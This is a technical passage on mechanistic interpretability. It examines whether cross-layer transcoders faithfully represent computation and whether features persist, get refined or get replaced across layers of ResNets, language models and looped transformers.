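The deletions are also limited as a test of whether a feature persists across layers. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance and hold them fixed over a range of layers. They do this because adding a latent's decoder vector at every layer as the model runs could double its effect. The model's output at layer 2 may help cause its output at layer 3, so the first addition may already have produced the change that the second one adds. But within the fixed range, the researchers supply the feature themselves at each layer, so the test cannot show whether the model would have carried it there.

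Deleting latents one at a time also misses a cause when other latents can take its place. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that most such deletions had no effect in CLTs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. On average, only about 185 latents for Gemma and about 255 for Llama had an effect when deleted.

### Working together or in sequence

Amplification is one reason why several MLPs may write when a feature is active. They may also be computing it together. After layers 5 and 6, the stream contains

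h_6 = h_4 + F_5(h_4) + F_6(h_4 + F_5(h_4))

If layer 6 doesn't use what layer 5 added, the two layers both work on h_4. Lindsey and colleagues call such layers "almost parallel branches". When a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can split one step across several layers. This splitting, called cross-layer superposition, was one of the original reasons for training dictionaries on many layers at once.

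Suppose a property p is present at layer 4. Layer 5 reads p and adds 0.6 of a feature q, and layer 6 reads p and adds another 0.4. Deleting layer 5's contribution leaves 0.4 of q. In a different network, layer 5 reads p and writes q, and layer 6 reads q and writes another feature, r. Deleting q also removes r. A cross-layer transcoder can represent either network with one latent that reads p and has a decoder vector at each layer. This is correct for the first network, which adds one new feature. The second adds two, and a single latent doesn't show that q produces r.

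The causal criterion is slightly awkward even in the first network, because layer 5's and layer 6's shares of q both descend from p, rather than layer 6's descending from layer 5's. It is more accurate to say that q forms over two layers and persists from then on.

Deletion can show whether layers work jointly or in sequence, but not whether a later layer amplifies a feature or produces a new one. If layer 6 reads q and adds more of it, deleting q at layer 5 leaves layer 6 with nothing to add, just as in the second network. One proposed test is to compare directions and count the later output as a new feature if it is nearly perpendicular to the earlier one. This would give wrong answers for features whose direction changes between layers. In the rotation example, layer 6 adds (-0.4, 0.8) to a feature that pointed along (1, 0), a cosine of about -0.45, even though it only relays a. Checking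 whether other features influence the output is a better test, though it takes more work.

### A network whose middle step disappears

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, listed at the ICML conference in 2026, shows that CLTs do confuse the two cases. It uses a network small enough to check by hand, which computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or -1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. There are two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons,

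e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the stream. If a = 1, b = -1, c = -1 and d = 1, then e and h are both 1, and i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If c changes to 1, h falls to 0 and so does i.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly using eight first-layer latents and no second-layer latents. Four of the eight correspond to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and write the intermediate values and the final answer together.

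For the input above, a latent of this kind could compute ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3), which is 1 on that input and 0 on the other 15. Its decoders would write e and h at the first layer and i at the second. Deleting e and h before the second layer reads them reduces i to 0 in the real network, but i stays at 1 in the CLT because it comes directly from the inputs. Per-layer transcoders kept the middle step, with second-layer latents that read only e, f, g and h.

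The CLT's version is wrong as a claim about persistence. The network uses two features to compute a third, but the CLT represents this with a single latent that spans both layers, which makes it look like one feature that persists.

One critic of the result wanted to see the CLT fail on inputs outside the 16, since a wrong circuit matters most when it leads to wrong predictions. A lookup table built from four latents like the one above does fail. With a = 2, b = -1 and c = d = 1, the network gives e = 2 and i = 1, while all four latents give 0. Lange, a coauthor, replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions on new inputs, because two different methods of multiplying can agree on every pair of numbers. He is right about the causal criterion, which concerns how the later feature was produced, because matching outputs cannot show that.

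### Why the penalty rewards the shortcut

Because the CLT's penalty uses the joined decoder vector, it is lower for one latent that spans several layers than for separate latents at each layer. A latent with decoder vectors of length 1 at four layers has a joined length of √4 = 2, while four latents that each write to one layer have a total length of 4. The tanh function widens the gap. If c and all the strengths are 1, the penalty without λ is tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 for the single latent and 4 × tanh(1) ≈ 3.05 for the four separate ones. Once an early latent is active, giving it another decoder adds much less to the penalty than activating a second latent at a later layer, and the loss has no term that favours keeping the model's own steps.

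The obvious remedy is to add up the lengths of the decoder vectors, as the first crosscoders did. Hansen tried this when training CLTs for the Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how active latents were spread over the layers, which may be due to the tanh. In the example, adding up the lengths raises the single latent's penalty only from 0.96 to 1.00, still far below 3.05. The change would matter more with a small c, because tanh would then be nearly linear.

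A CLT can skip only so much. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a latent's input, before the threshold, is a weighted sum. If the latent fires on the pairs (x, y) and (z, w), it must therefore also fire on (x, w) or (z, y). So in the toy network, a latent that fires only on true inputs can cover just one of them. Two XORs need four such latents, and each further XOR doubles the number. For 20 XORs, a table of this kind would need more than a million latents, while the two-step method needs 41 neurons. The toy result shows that the loss can favour a shortcut, but not how often language models have one that needs few enough latents.

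### Evidence from language models

The researchers looked for signs of the same behaviour in GPT-2 Small. In their CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. This fits the theory, but the pattern may not hold generally. One group in the replications that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce found instead that the number of latents per layer generally rose through the model before dropping sharply near the end.

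In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, the latents' cumulative contribution to the top output grew roughly linearly from the first layer to the last with per-layer transcoders. With the CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers. The two dictionaries came from different groups, so training differences may explain some of the difference. A CLT also assigns a persistent feature to the layer where it starts, so even a perfectly faithful CLT would produce the same pattern if the model had many features that start early and persist.

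Their most specific case is the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders contain some features that promote all forms of the word, such as "sold" and "sale", and others that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote another verb in that tense. Together, the two groups lead the model to predict "sell". The verb-list features fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 new verb-list prompts and in none of 20 controls. When the researchers steered against the verb-list features, the model predicted "selling" instead, and the same happened in a licence text they had made up.

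The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features in the CLT. Its graph connects the features for "sell" mainly to latents in the first two layers, which suggests pure memorisation. The other graph suggests that the model relies heavily on general grammar and uses memory to correct the result. The steering result favours the second account, because steering changed the model's own output on text it cannot have memorised. But this shows only that the verb-list direction matters, and the researchers accept that the CLT might be right about this prompt.

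Per-layer transcoders are an imperfect standard too. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 of them in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found that only latents closely aligned with a single MLP neuron correspond reliably to something in the MLP. In late layers, these latents account for about half or more of all activity. The other latents respond differently from the MLP to small changes in the input. The steered verb-list features are in late layers, so it would be useful to compare them with single neurons.

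CLTs also don't skip every intermediate step. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes how the CLT's graph has a Texas feature active before the answer. Replacing that feature with one for California changed the model's own answer to "Sacramento". CLTs therefore seem to have a real bias toward skipping steps, but its size in large models is still unknown. A middle step that appears in a CLT's graph and passes such a test is good evidence that the model uses that step, while the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model has none.

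### Can training keep the steps apart?

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, explains why researchers might have expected fewer shortcuts. Many algorithms can sort a list, but if two of them must hold the same contents in memory after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. Likewise, a transcoder that has to match each layer's output has little room to compute it differently from the original model. A CLT is less constrained, because an early latent can supply the right output at every later layer without using the intermediate results.

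Even a single-layer transcoder can use a different mechanism from the network it imitates. Olah trained one on a network that computes absolute values, and repeated one input many times in the training data. The transcoder learned a latent for that input, although the network treats it like any other. He largely fixed this by also penalising the difference between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the network, which encouraged the transcoder to respond to small changes in the input as the network does.

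The same penalty would expose the skipped step in the XOR network. When i is active, a small increase in e raises i by the same amount, but the CLT's second-layer latents are inactive and do not respond. The penalty would also penalise a correct CLT, however. If layers 5 and 6 both compute q from p, layer 6 responds to p, but a CLT that attributes both computations to one layer-5 latent has no layer-6 latent that does. Matching the Jacobian layer by layer would force the CLT to use a second latent for q, undoing the simplification that CLTs were meant to provide.

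A less drastic proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, say five. This would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but it would also split a feature that lasts for 20 layers into several pieces.

### A feature erased and computed again

Suppose layer 5 writes a feature along v, the MLP at layer 6 erases it, and the MLP at layer 9 writes it again. A single CLT latent can represent this whole history as one feature with a gap, using decoder vectors v, −v and v at layers 5, 6 and 9. Its direct influence on a later latent depends on the sum of the decoder vectors written up to that point. That sum is v when layer 6 reads the stream, zero for layers 7 to 9, and v again from layer 10.

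Under the causal criterion, the answer depends on where layer 9 gets its information. If layer 9 recomputes the feature from the input words, the feature there is a new one with the same content, and deleting v at layer 5 does not affect it. If the model copied the information to another direction or another token before the erasure, and layer 9 only copies it back, the causal line is unbroken and the feature has persisted. The decoder vectors are the same in both cases.

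Deletion can also mislead here. Ameisen and colleagues note that normally inactive parts of a model may respond to a deletion and dampen its effect. For example, layer 9 might usually rely on the copy from layer 5 but recompute the feature when that copy is missing. The feature would then survive the deletion and seem independent of layer 5, even though it depended on layer 5 in the undisturbed run. Philosophers of causation call this pre-emption, as when a stone breaks a window that a second stone, already on its way, would have broken anyway. The standard answer is to hold the backup inactive while deleting the original, which requires knowing where the backup is.

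Descent can also be partial, as in the loop between Copenhagen and Denmark. Some of the later Copenhagen feature's activity comes from earlier Copenhagen features, and some comes through the Denmark feature. If the shares were 70% and 30%, the later feature would be mostly a continuation of the earlier one and partly a new inference from the country back to its capital. The criterion then gives a proportion instead of a yes or no, and a diagram with a single Copenhagen node leaves out the 30% that came through Denmark.

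## Whether layers refine a representation or replace it

How often features in two layers match, under any criterion, depends on what the layers in between do. Successive layers may refine a single estimate, so that the states at layers 5 and 20 describe the same quantities, but more accurately at layer 20. Researchers could then assume by default that features persist. Or each layer may build a new representation from the previous one, as in the usual account of deep learning, where layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects. Features would then rarely persist, and researchers would need evidence for each claim that one did.

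If layers refine a representation, the four criteria should mostly agree, because a feature tends to keep its direction and fire on the same inputs, and its later values come from its earlier ones. If layers replace it, the criteria disagree, because direction and firing no longer match but a fitted map can still link an old feature to the new one computed from it, such as a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

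### Estimates that improve from block to block

The refinement view began with image networks. A residual network, or ResNet, consists of blocks that add their output to their input, as the layers of a transformer do. By 2016, researchers knew that removing almost any one block from a trained ResNet barely reduced its accuracy. Removing any layer from VGG, an older kind of network that lacks these additions, raised its error on a ten-class task to about 90%, the rate expected from random guessing. If each ResNet block built a new representation, removing one should have done similar damage, because the next block would no longer have received the representation it was trained to use.

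Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, explained this by dividing the network into stages, which are runs of blocks whose states have the same size. On their account, the first block of a stage roughly estimates each feature and the following blocks refine the estimate. New features appear only between stages, where a projection changes the size of the state.

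They also gave a definition of what it means to preserve a feature's identity. Let a_k be the value of one unit after block k, and A the value that the unit is converging towards. Identity is preserved if

E[a_k − A] = 0

where the average runs over inputs. The estimate may be wrong on any single image, but it must not be too high or too low on average. Subtracting the same equation for block k − 1 gives E[a_k − a_(k−1)] = 0. The difference inside the brackets is what block k added, so every block's addition must average zero.

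Greff and colleagues tested the prediction on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 images. In the first three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero, and its standard deviation shrank from block to block, as it should if the estimates converge. In the fourth stage, which has three blocks, the estimates were too low on average. Greff and colleagues call this a probable weak link in the architecture, but another possibility is that the theory fails there.

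The successes are weaker evidence than they seem. A is unknown, so the test needs a substitute, and the obvious one is the stage's last output. The spread around that output must be zero at the last block, whatever the blocks do. The average error can also be zero when a unit switches from tracking fur to tracking wheels, provided both have the same average strength. Because the definition ties a feature to one unit, it is a strict form of the direction criterion. In the rotation example, layer 6 always lowers the first coordinate when only a is active, so a doesn't count as the same feature under this definition.

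Pictures of what individual units respond to give more direct support for refinement. Greff and colleagues reproduce one showing the nine image patches that most strongly activate a filter in each block of a stage. In the first block, six patches show shiny highlights and three show light sources. In later blocks, eight of the nine show highlights. The filter becomes more selective but still responds to highlights, much as the BERT latent for "left" narrowed to one sense of the word.

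### Blocks as steps down the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, put the idea in terms of the loss, the number that training reduces. Block j turns the state h_j into h_j + F_j(h_j). If F_j is small, a first-order expansion of the loss L gives

L(h_(j+1)) ≈ L(h_j) + F_j(h_j) · g_j

where g_j is the gradient of the loss at h_j, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Doing this for every block from i to the end, where the final state is h_N, gives

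L(h_N) ≈ L(h_i) + Σ_j F_j(h_j) · g_j

Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours blocks whose output has a negative dot product with the gradient. If the gradient is (2, −1) and a block adds (−0.1, 0.1), the dot product is −0.3 and the loss falls by about 0.3. Each block then acts like one step of gradient descent, applied to the state instead of the weights. (The expansion applies the loss to intermediate states as if the final classifier could read them, which is also the logit lens's assumption.)

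In four kinds of ResNet trained on small images, the cosine between a block's output and the gradient was negative for all blocks, and more strongly negative for the higher ones. In two of the designs, the first few blocks changed the state drastically, adding vectors up to twice as long as the state, and removing them severely damaged performance. The higher blocks made small changes, and most could be removed with little effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that the lower blocks learn new representations and the higher ones refine them. The difference was much smaller in the other two designs, where separate convolution layers between the stages could change the representation.

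A negative cosine shows that a block improves the prediction, but not that it keeps the features. A block that erased "France" and wrote "Paris" would also move the state against the gradient if "Paris" were the right answer. At the last block of the 110-layer ResNet, the cosine was only about −0.1, so about 99% of the squared length of the block's output lay in directions that leave the loss unchanged to first order. Changes in those directions could replace features. "Refinement" can therefore mean that a feature's estimate improves, as Greff and colleagues intended, or that the prediction improves, but only the first meaning implies that features persist.

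### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Most of the evidence that language models refine their representations is about predictions. For example, the tuned lens's readouts converge layer by layer on the model's final output. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, also cites self-repair, in which later layers make up for damage to earlier ones.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) repeated the removal experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia models. They deleted each layer in turn, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, then compared the altered model's predictions with the original's on a million tokens. The altered models generally kept 72 to 95% of the original accuracy without retraining. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Swapping two neighbouring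 middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages:

| Stage | Where | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention is mostly local, and deletion is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build features of the text | Probes improve quickly, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the output |
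| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove features and tokens that no longer help | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

They warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, more than one stage can occur at once, and some kinds of token may be processed differently.

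### What a harmless swap shows

Let A and B be neighbouring layers with updates F_A and F_B. In the normal order, B reads a state that already contains A's update. Write d_B for the change this makes to B's own update:

d_B = F_B(h + F_A(h)) − F_B(h)

Let d_A be the corresponding change in A's update when B runs first. The two orders produce states that differ by d_B − d_A. A swap is harmless if this difference is small or does not affect what later layers compute.

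Both changes are small when the layers do unrelated work. If layer A adds a feature about coffee and layer B adds one about verb tense, neither depends on the other, so their order does not matter. Yet both layers have added new features rather than refined existing ones.

The difference is also small when the changes are large but equal. Suppose a feature should reach strength 8 and starts at 0, and each layer adds half of what is still missing. A adds 4 and B adds 2, for a total of 6. B alone would have added 4, so d_B is −2, and by symmetry so is d_A. Swapping the layers changes nothing, although how much each one adds depends heavily on whether the other has already run. Deleting either layer leaves the feature at 4 instead of 6, which fits the finding that deletion does more harm than swapping.

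So a harmless swap is consistent with both refinement and unrelated additions. It is evidence against a third arrangement, in which B needs a result that A has just computed, as in the XOR network where the second layer combines the first layer's outputs.

It also limits how fast features can turn. Suppose layer 6 rotates the stream as in the earlier example, and layer 7 reads a along its new direction. If layer 7 runs first, it reads b instead of a, as the logit lens did. Errors like this would be common if neighbouring layers used very different directions. But each swap moves a layer by only one place, so a feature that turned 5 degrees per layer could still be readable after any swap and yet end up far from its original direction, as in the chain problem.

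### How language models use their depth

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied larger models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B on maths problems. They compared each layer's update with the state it was added to, using relative size and cosine similarity, and found a sharp change near the middle of the network. After the first few layers, updates in the first half tend to point partly against the existing state, which suggests erasure. In the second half, updates are smaller relative to the state and mostly point along it, which suggests strengthening. As Csordás and colleagues acknowledge, if a layer erases one feature and writes a new one at right angles to the state, only the erasure affects the cosine, so the measure can miss the new feature.

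They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much every later layer's update changed. Later updates changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network, but little when it was in the second half. Skipping a layer in the second half also barely affected later tokens, although it mattered just as much for the current prediction. The logit lens's readouts also begin to approach the final output about halfway through the network. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half refines the next token's probabilities and does not compute results for other layers to build on.

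If layers built on one another's results, harder problems should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues found no such increase for questions with more reasoning steps or for harder maths problems, though they used only 20 examples per level. They also fitted linear maps from every layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to every layer of a separately trained 14-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model seems to spread the same computation over more layers. A feature that lasts five layers in one model might then last ten in a model twice as deep, so a raw count of layers would be a poor measure of persistence.

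Later studies mostly agree about the late layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same under-use in Qwen models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to reason. In protein models, *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that skipping late layers usually has little effect on the remaining computation. The result on difficulty is less certain. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), models trained for a relational reasoning task under a less constrained regime used more layers to combine information and reached plausible predictions earlier on easier problems.

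*DepthBench* (2026) found that the state changes by larger and less even amounts from layer to layer with hyper-connections and one other alternative than with the ordinary residual stream. Gradual change may therefore be partly a result of using the ordinary residual stream rather than a general property of deep networks.

### Small steps without a shared path

When each layer changes the representation only slightly, the layers are not necessarily improving it step by step. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a network may use depth: its layers may build increasingly abstract features, follow a smooth path in small steps, or each make a noisy attempt at the same transformation, so that their errors partly cancel.

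In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turn the state by nearly 90 degrees, while the middle layers turn it by about 26 degrees each for 99.6% of tokens. The exceptions are mostly the first tokens of documents, which hardly change in these layers. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turns the state by a smaller angle, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. This counts against the view that extra layers add new levels of abstraction. But successive updates are only weakly correlated, so the state does not follow a smooth path.

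How the loss falls with depth is a second clue. If ℓ layers each contribute a share of 1/ℓ with independent errors, the errors partly cancel, leaving a total error of about 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it should fall as 1/ℓ. In a fully trained network that followed a smooth path, it would typically fall as 1/ℓ³. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla language models and found an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the prediction for averaging. They cannot exclude other mechanisms that would give the same exponent.

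Averaging differs somewhat from refinement as Greff and colleagues meant it, because no layer has to improve on the previous layer's estimate. Averaging is more like the earlier case in which layers 5 and 6 each add part of q. The feature would count as persisting under the direction and firing criteria, even though neither layer computes its part from the other's.

### Layers that respond to one another

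If layers only averaged independent attempts, each should write much the same update whatever the neighbouring layers do. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how far layers depart from this. For two layers, they divide d_B, defined above, by the size of B's actual update. For three or more, they run every subset of the layers and subtract what the smaller subsets account for, which leaves the part of the computation that requires all of the layers together.

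Across seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, the measure rose over training for every group size up to six. For pairs, it rose from 0.30–0.43 at the start to 0.52–0.80 at the end. In all 35 combinations of model and group size, deleting the joint part did more damage than deleting a random vector of the same length. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting the three-layer joint part multiplied the perplexity by 809, while deleting the random vector doubled it. The margins were much smaller in Amber-7B.

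Kim and Lim take this as evidence that deep models do more than accumulate independent refinements. That is right, but refinements can also depend on each other. In the halving example, B's update is 2 and d_B is −2, so the measure is 1. Three halving layers also give 1. Refining a single number step by step therefore scores higher than the average pair of layers in any of the seven models. A high score is evidence against averaging by independent layers, but it does not distinguish refinement from construction, because later layers respond to earlier ones in both cases.

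Their experiments also show that layers can still do a lot when the states before and after them are similar. They removed blocks of two to four neighbouring layers from each model. In the Pythia models, removing the blocks whose states were most alike did less damage than removing those whose states were least alike. In Amber-7B it did more damage, raising the perplexity from 11 to between 32 and 56, compared with between 26 and 35 for the least similar blocks.

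A layer can partly reverse the update made by the layer before it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average cosine between neighbouring updates was about −0.2, with the opposition mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. Strengthening one layer's update made the next layer oppose it more, roughly in proportion, which shows that the second layer responds to the first.

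The second layer reverses only part of what the first layer writes and strengthens the rest. Patrawala and colleagues linearised the second layer and examined its response to the 50 directions that contribute most to the first layer's update. The responses clustered around −1 and 0.5. A response near −1 means that the second layer subtracts about as much as the first layer wrote, cancelling it, while a response near 0.5 means that it adds about half as much again. An SAE trained on the first layer's state would find both kinds of direction without distinguishing between them.

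Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next layer uses additional context to remove the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next would then remove two of them. They have not tested this. If they are right, the network refines its interpretation of the token by discarding features, so refining the interpretation involves replacing the set of features behind it.

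The finding also limits what the swapping experiments can show. GPT-2, one of the two families without this reversal, is also the one that held up best when its layers were deleted and swapped. In a model with strong reversal, a swap would make the correcting layer run before the layer it corrects.

### Looped transformers

Refinement should be clearest in a network that applies the same weights repeatedly. Jastrzębski and colleagues call this reuse of weights a basic requirement for a truly iterative procedure, and they tested it by applying the last block of a trained ResNet an extra 20 times. Once they scaled down the block's output to stop the state from exploding, accuracy on borderline images rose from 43% to 53%, though there were only about 51 such images. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) similarly repeats a range of layers in ordinary language models, and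 also has to damp the updates to keep the state stable.

Looped transformers have this repetition built in from the start of training. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that in many of them the state settles into a cycle. Each layer in the loop approaches its own distinct fixed point, and every pass repeats stages like those of an ordinary network. The state at each layer is then refined from one pass to the next, while neighbouring layers within a pass can hold quite different states.

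Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, examined whether concepts persist from one pass to the next. They treated each application of a layer as a separate layer and fitted separate lenses to the ends of different passes. One of their two looped models, Ouro, runs a stack of 48 layers four times and is trained to give a usable prediction from the state at the end of every pass. The other, Huginn, repeats a core of four layers (16 times in these experiments) and feeds the encoded input back in each time.

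When Ouro is given a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, its first pass shows only words such as "boots". "Italy" appears in the second pass and remains in the third and fourth, so the concept persists by the firing criterion. But when Wang and Reid used the averaged Jacobian to carry the second pass's state into the third, "Italy" was missing from the result, even though both passes' actual states contain it. They infer that Ouro converts its conclusions into output tokens at the end of each pass and builds the concept again in the next.

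A failed translation does not establish that later passes start afresh, because an averaged linear map can miss a connection that varies with the prompt. Interventions provide stronger evidence. Swapping one concept for another in the second pass alone produced the matching new answer in 21% of trials, and repeating the swap in every remaining pass raised this to 38%. In the trials that failed, the new answer rose at first, then fell as the original returned. Deleting a single concept's direction in the second pass changed none of 42 correct answers, but deleting the ten directions that best described the state left only 6 of the 42 correct. The later passes can rebuild one missing concept, but they need other material from the second pass to do it, so they do not start afresh.

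Huginn looks like a much better case of persistence, because both the directions and the firing match across repetitions. An answer computed by the second or third repetition remains readable through all 16, and lenses fitted independently to different repetitions are nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.9991 at matching positions. Yet when Wang and Reid stopped feeding in the input from the eighth repetition onward, the answer's median rank fell immediately from 11 to 2,749, and soon afterwards to chance. When they substituted the input of a different prompt, the output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when they changed only the last few repetitions.

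Cutting off the input puts the model in a condition it never encountered in training, and a new input might overwrite a memory that would otherwise have lasted. Still, the two experiments together make it likely that Wang and Reid are right that the model continuously recomputes the answer, with a memory of about two repetitions. If so, the answer at the sixteenth repetition is mostly a fresh copy under the causal criterion, although it matches the answer at the third in every other respect. The two models differ in size, design and training, so the study cannot show which of these differences makes one rebuild its concepts from its own output and the other from the input.

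### Refinement within stages, replacement between them

Several of these studies suggest that some layers refine a representation and others replace it. Greff and colleagues expected refinement within a stage and new features between stages. Jastrzębski and colleagues found new representations in the lower blocks and refinement in the higher ones. Lad and colleagues' four stages and the Jacobian lens's three blocks of layers follow the same pattern.

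Liu and colleagues' results rule out a new level of abstraction at every layer, but they allow for groups of layers that work on the same task. To illustrate this, they gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", garbled the landmark's name, and restored the original state at one layer and token at a time to see where this brought back the answer "Seattle". Two groups of layers stood out, an earlier one that gathers information about the landmark and a later one that extracts the city. Within each group, the effect was spread over many layers. A feature for the landmark could therefore persist throughout the first group and be replaced by a feature for the city in the second.

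The view that layers refine a representation within a stage and replace it between stages is the best supported for the state as a whole, but it is harder to apply to a single feature. In Greff and colleagues' ResNets, the architecture marks the boundaries between stages. A transformer's stream has the same size throughout, so researchers draw the boundaries from averages over many tokens. Features can also appear and disappear within a stage. When Claude Opus 4.5 works out a sum, 42 replaces the intermediate result 21 within the middle block, and Patrawala and colleagues found reversals from one layer to the next. A match between layers 12 and 16 of the same stage is therefore more believable than one between layers 2 and 30, but showing that a feature persisted still requires evidence about that particular feature.

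## Whether features drift together

A feature's direction can change at every layer, even within a stage where the feature persists. How much this matters depends on whether the other features change with it. If a single map takes every feature's direction at layer 5 to its direction at layer 20, the network has in effect only changed coordinates. Anyone who knows the map can translate any feature, including those not used to find it, and has good grounds for calling the two versions the same. If each feature turns in its own way, no such map exists, and knowing how "France" moved doesn't help predict how "coffee" moved. Any claim that two features are the same must then rest on when they fire or on causal evidence.

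A third feature, c, in the rotation example shows the difference. At layer 5, feature a points along (1, 0), b along (0, 1) and c along (0.6, 0.8), so c has a cosine of 0.6 with a and 0.8 with b. Layer 6 turns a and b by about 53 degrees. If it turns c too, c ends up at (-0.28, 0.96), and its cosines with a and b are still 0.6 and 0.8. If c stays where it was, its cosine with a becomes 1 and its cosine with b becomes 0.

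A map fitted to a and b alone predicts (-0.28, 0.96) for c. This is exactly right if the three features drift together. If c did not move, the prediction has a cosine of only 0.6 with c's real direction, which is worse than assuming that nothing moved. Researchers can therefore look for common drift by comparing the relations between features at two layers, or by fitting a map to some features and testing it on others.

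### Comparing relations and fitting rotations

The idea of comparing relations comes from a dispute in the philosophy of mind. Paul Churchland proposed that what a network's state represents depends on its position among the network's other states. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that networks with different numbers of units have different spaces, so we cannot say whether two states have the same position. In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered the objection in *Content and Cluster Analysis*. They measured the distances between states within each network and compared the two sets of distances, which requires no common space. They trained networks with different input encodings and different numbers of hidden units to classify colours, and found that the distances were very similar across networks. Neuroscientists have used the same method since 2008 under the name representational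 similarity analysis.

The relational similarity of two layers in a network is the correlation between their tables of cosines between concepts. A similar comparison revealed three blocks of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If all the cosines and all the vectors' lengths are identical at both layers, a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, maps every vector at one layer exactly onto its counterpart at the other.

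Relational similarity can miss a good deal of individual drift, because a high correlation between the tables guarantees much less than identical tables do. Suppose every concept follows a common rotation but also gains a component of its own, at right angles to everything else and three quarters as long as the original vector. Each concept then ends up about 37 degrees from where the rotation alone would have put it. Every cosine in the table shrinks to 0.64 of its old value, but the correlation between the tables is still 1.

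Fitting the rotation directly is a stricter test. Let the rows of X be the concept vectors at the earlier layer and the rows of Y those at the later one. The task, known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, is to find the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

‖XR − Y‖²

The solution is R = UVᵀ, where XᵀY = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition. An orthogonal matrix preserves every angle, so it is much more constrained than the unrestricted linear maps discussed earlier.

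A rotation is still flexible enough to give a misleading fit. Concept vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are often nearly perpendicular, and a rotation can carry any set of perpendicular directions to any other set of the same size. So the rotation, too, has to be tested on concepts left out of the fit. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which fits rotations between languages, also notes that with 750 examples in a stream of at least 3,072 dimensions, the data determine the map only for directions that the examples span.

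Restricting the map to a rotation can also help. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared language models trained separately on different languages. With no map, the nearest state in the other model was the right match in 0.2% of cases. A single rotation raised this to 88.7%. More flexible maps had smaller reconstruction errors but found the right match less often, perhaps because they distort the angles between states.

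### Concept vectors for mathematics

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) applied both tests to the layers of four language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The concepts came from a bank of 201 mathematical concepts, such as "ring" and "metric space". A language model wrote up to 90 short texts for each concept. A concept's vector at a given layer is the mean state at the last token of its texts, minus the average of these means over all concepts.

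The cosine between a concept's vectors at neighbouring layers was 0.88 to 0.90. Gangloff built 20 pseudo-concepts, each from 90 texts drawn at random from the whole collection, and got the same numbers. This suggests that the drift affects everything in the residual stream and has little to do with particular concepts. Relational similarity between layers was 0.98 to 0.99, far above the cosine for any single concept.

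Gangloff fitted the map on 75% of the concepts and used it to predict the vectors of the rest. The table gives the cosine between the predicted and actual vectors as a range over the four models.

| Distance | No map | Fitted orthogonal map |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring layers | 0.87–0.96 | 0.94–0.98 |
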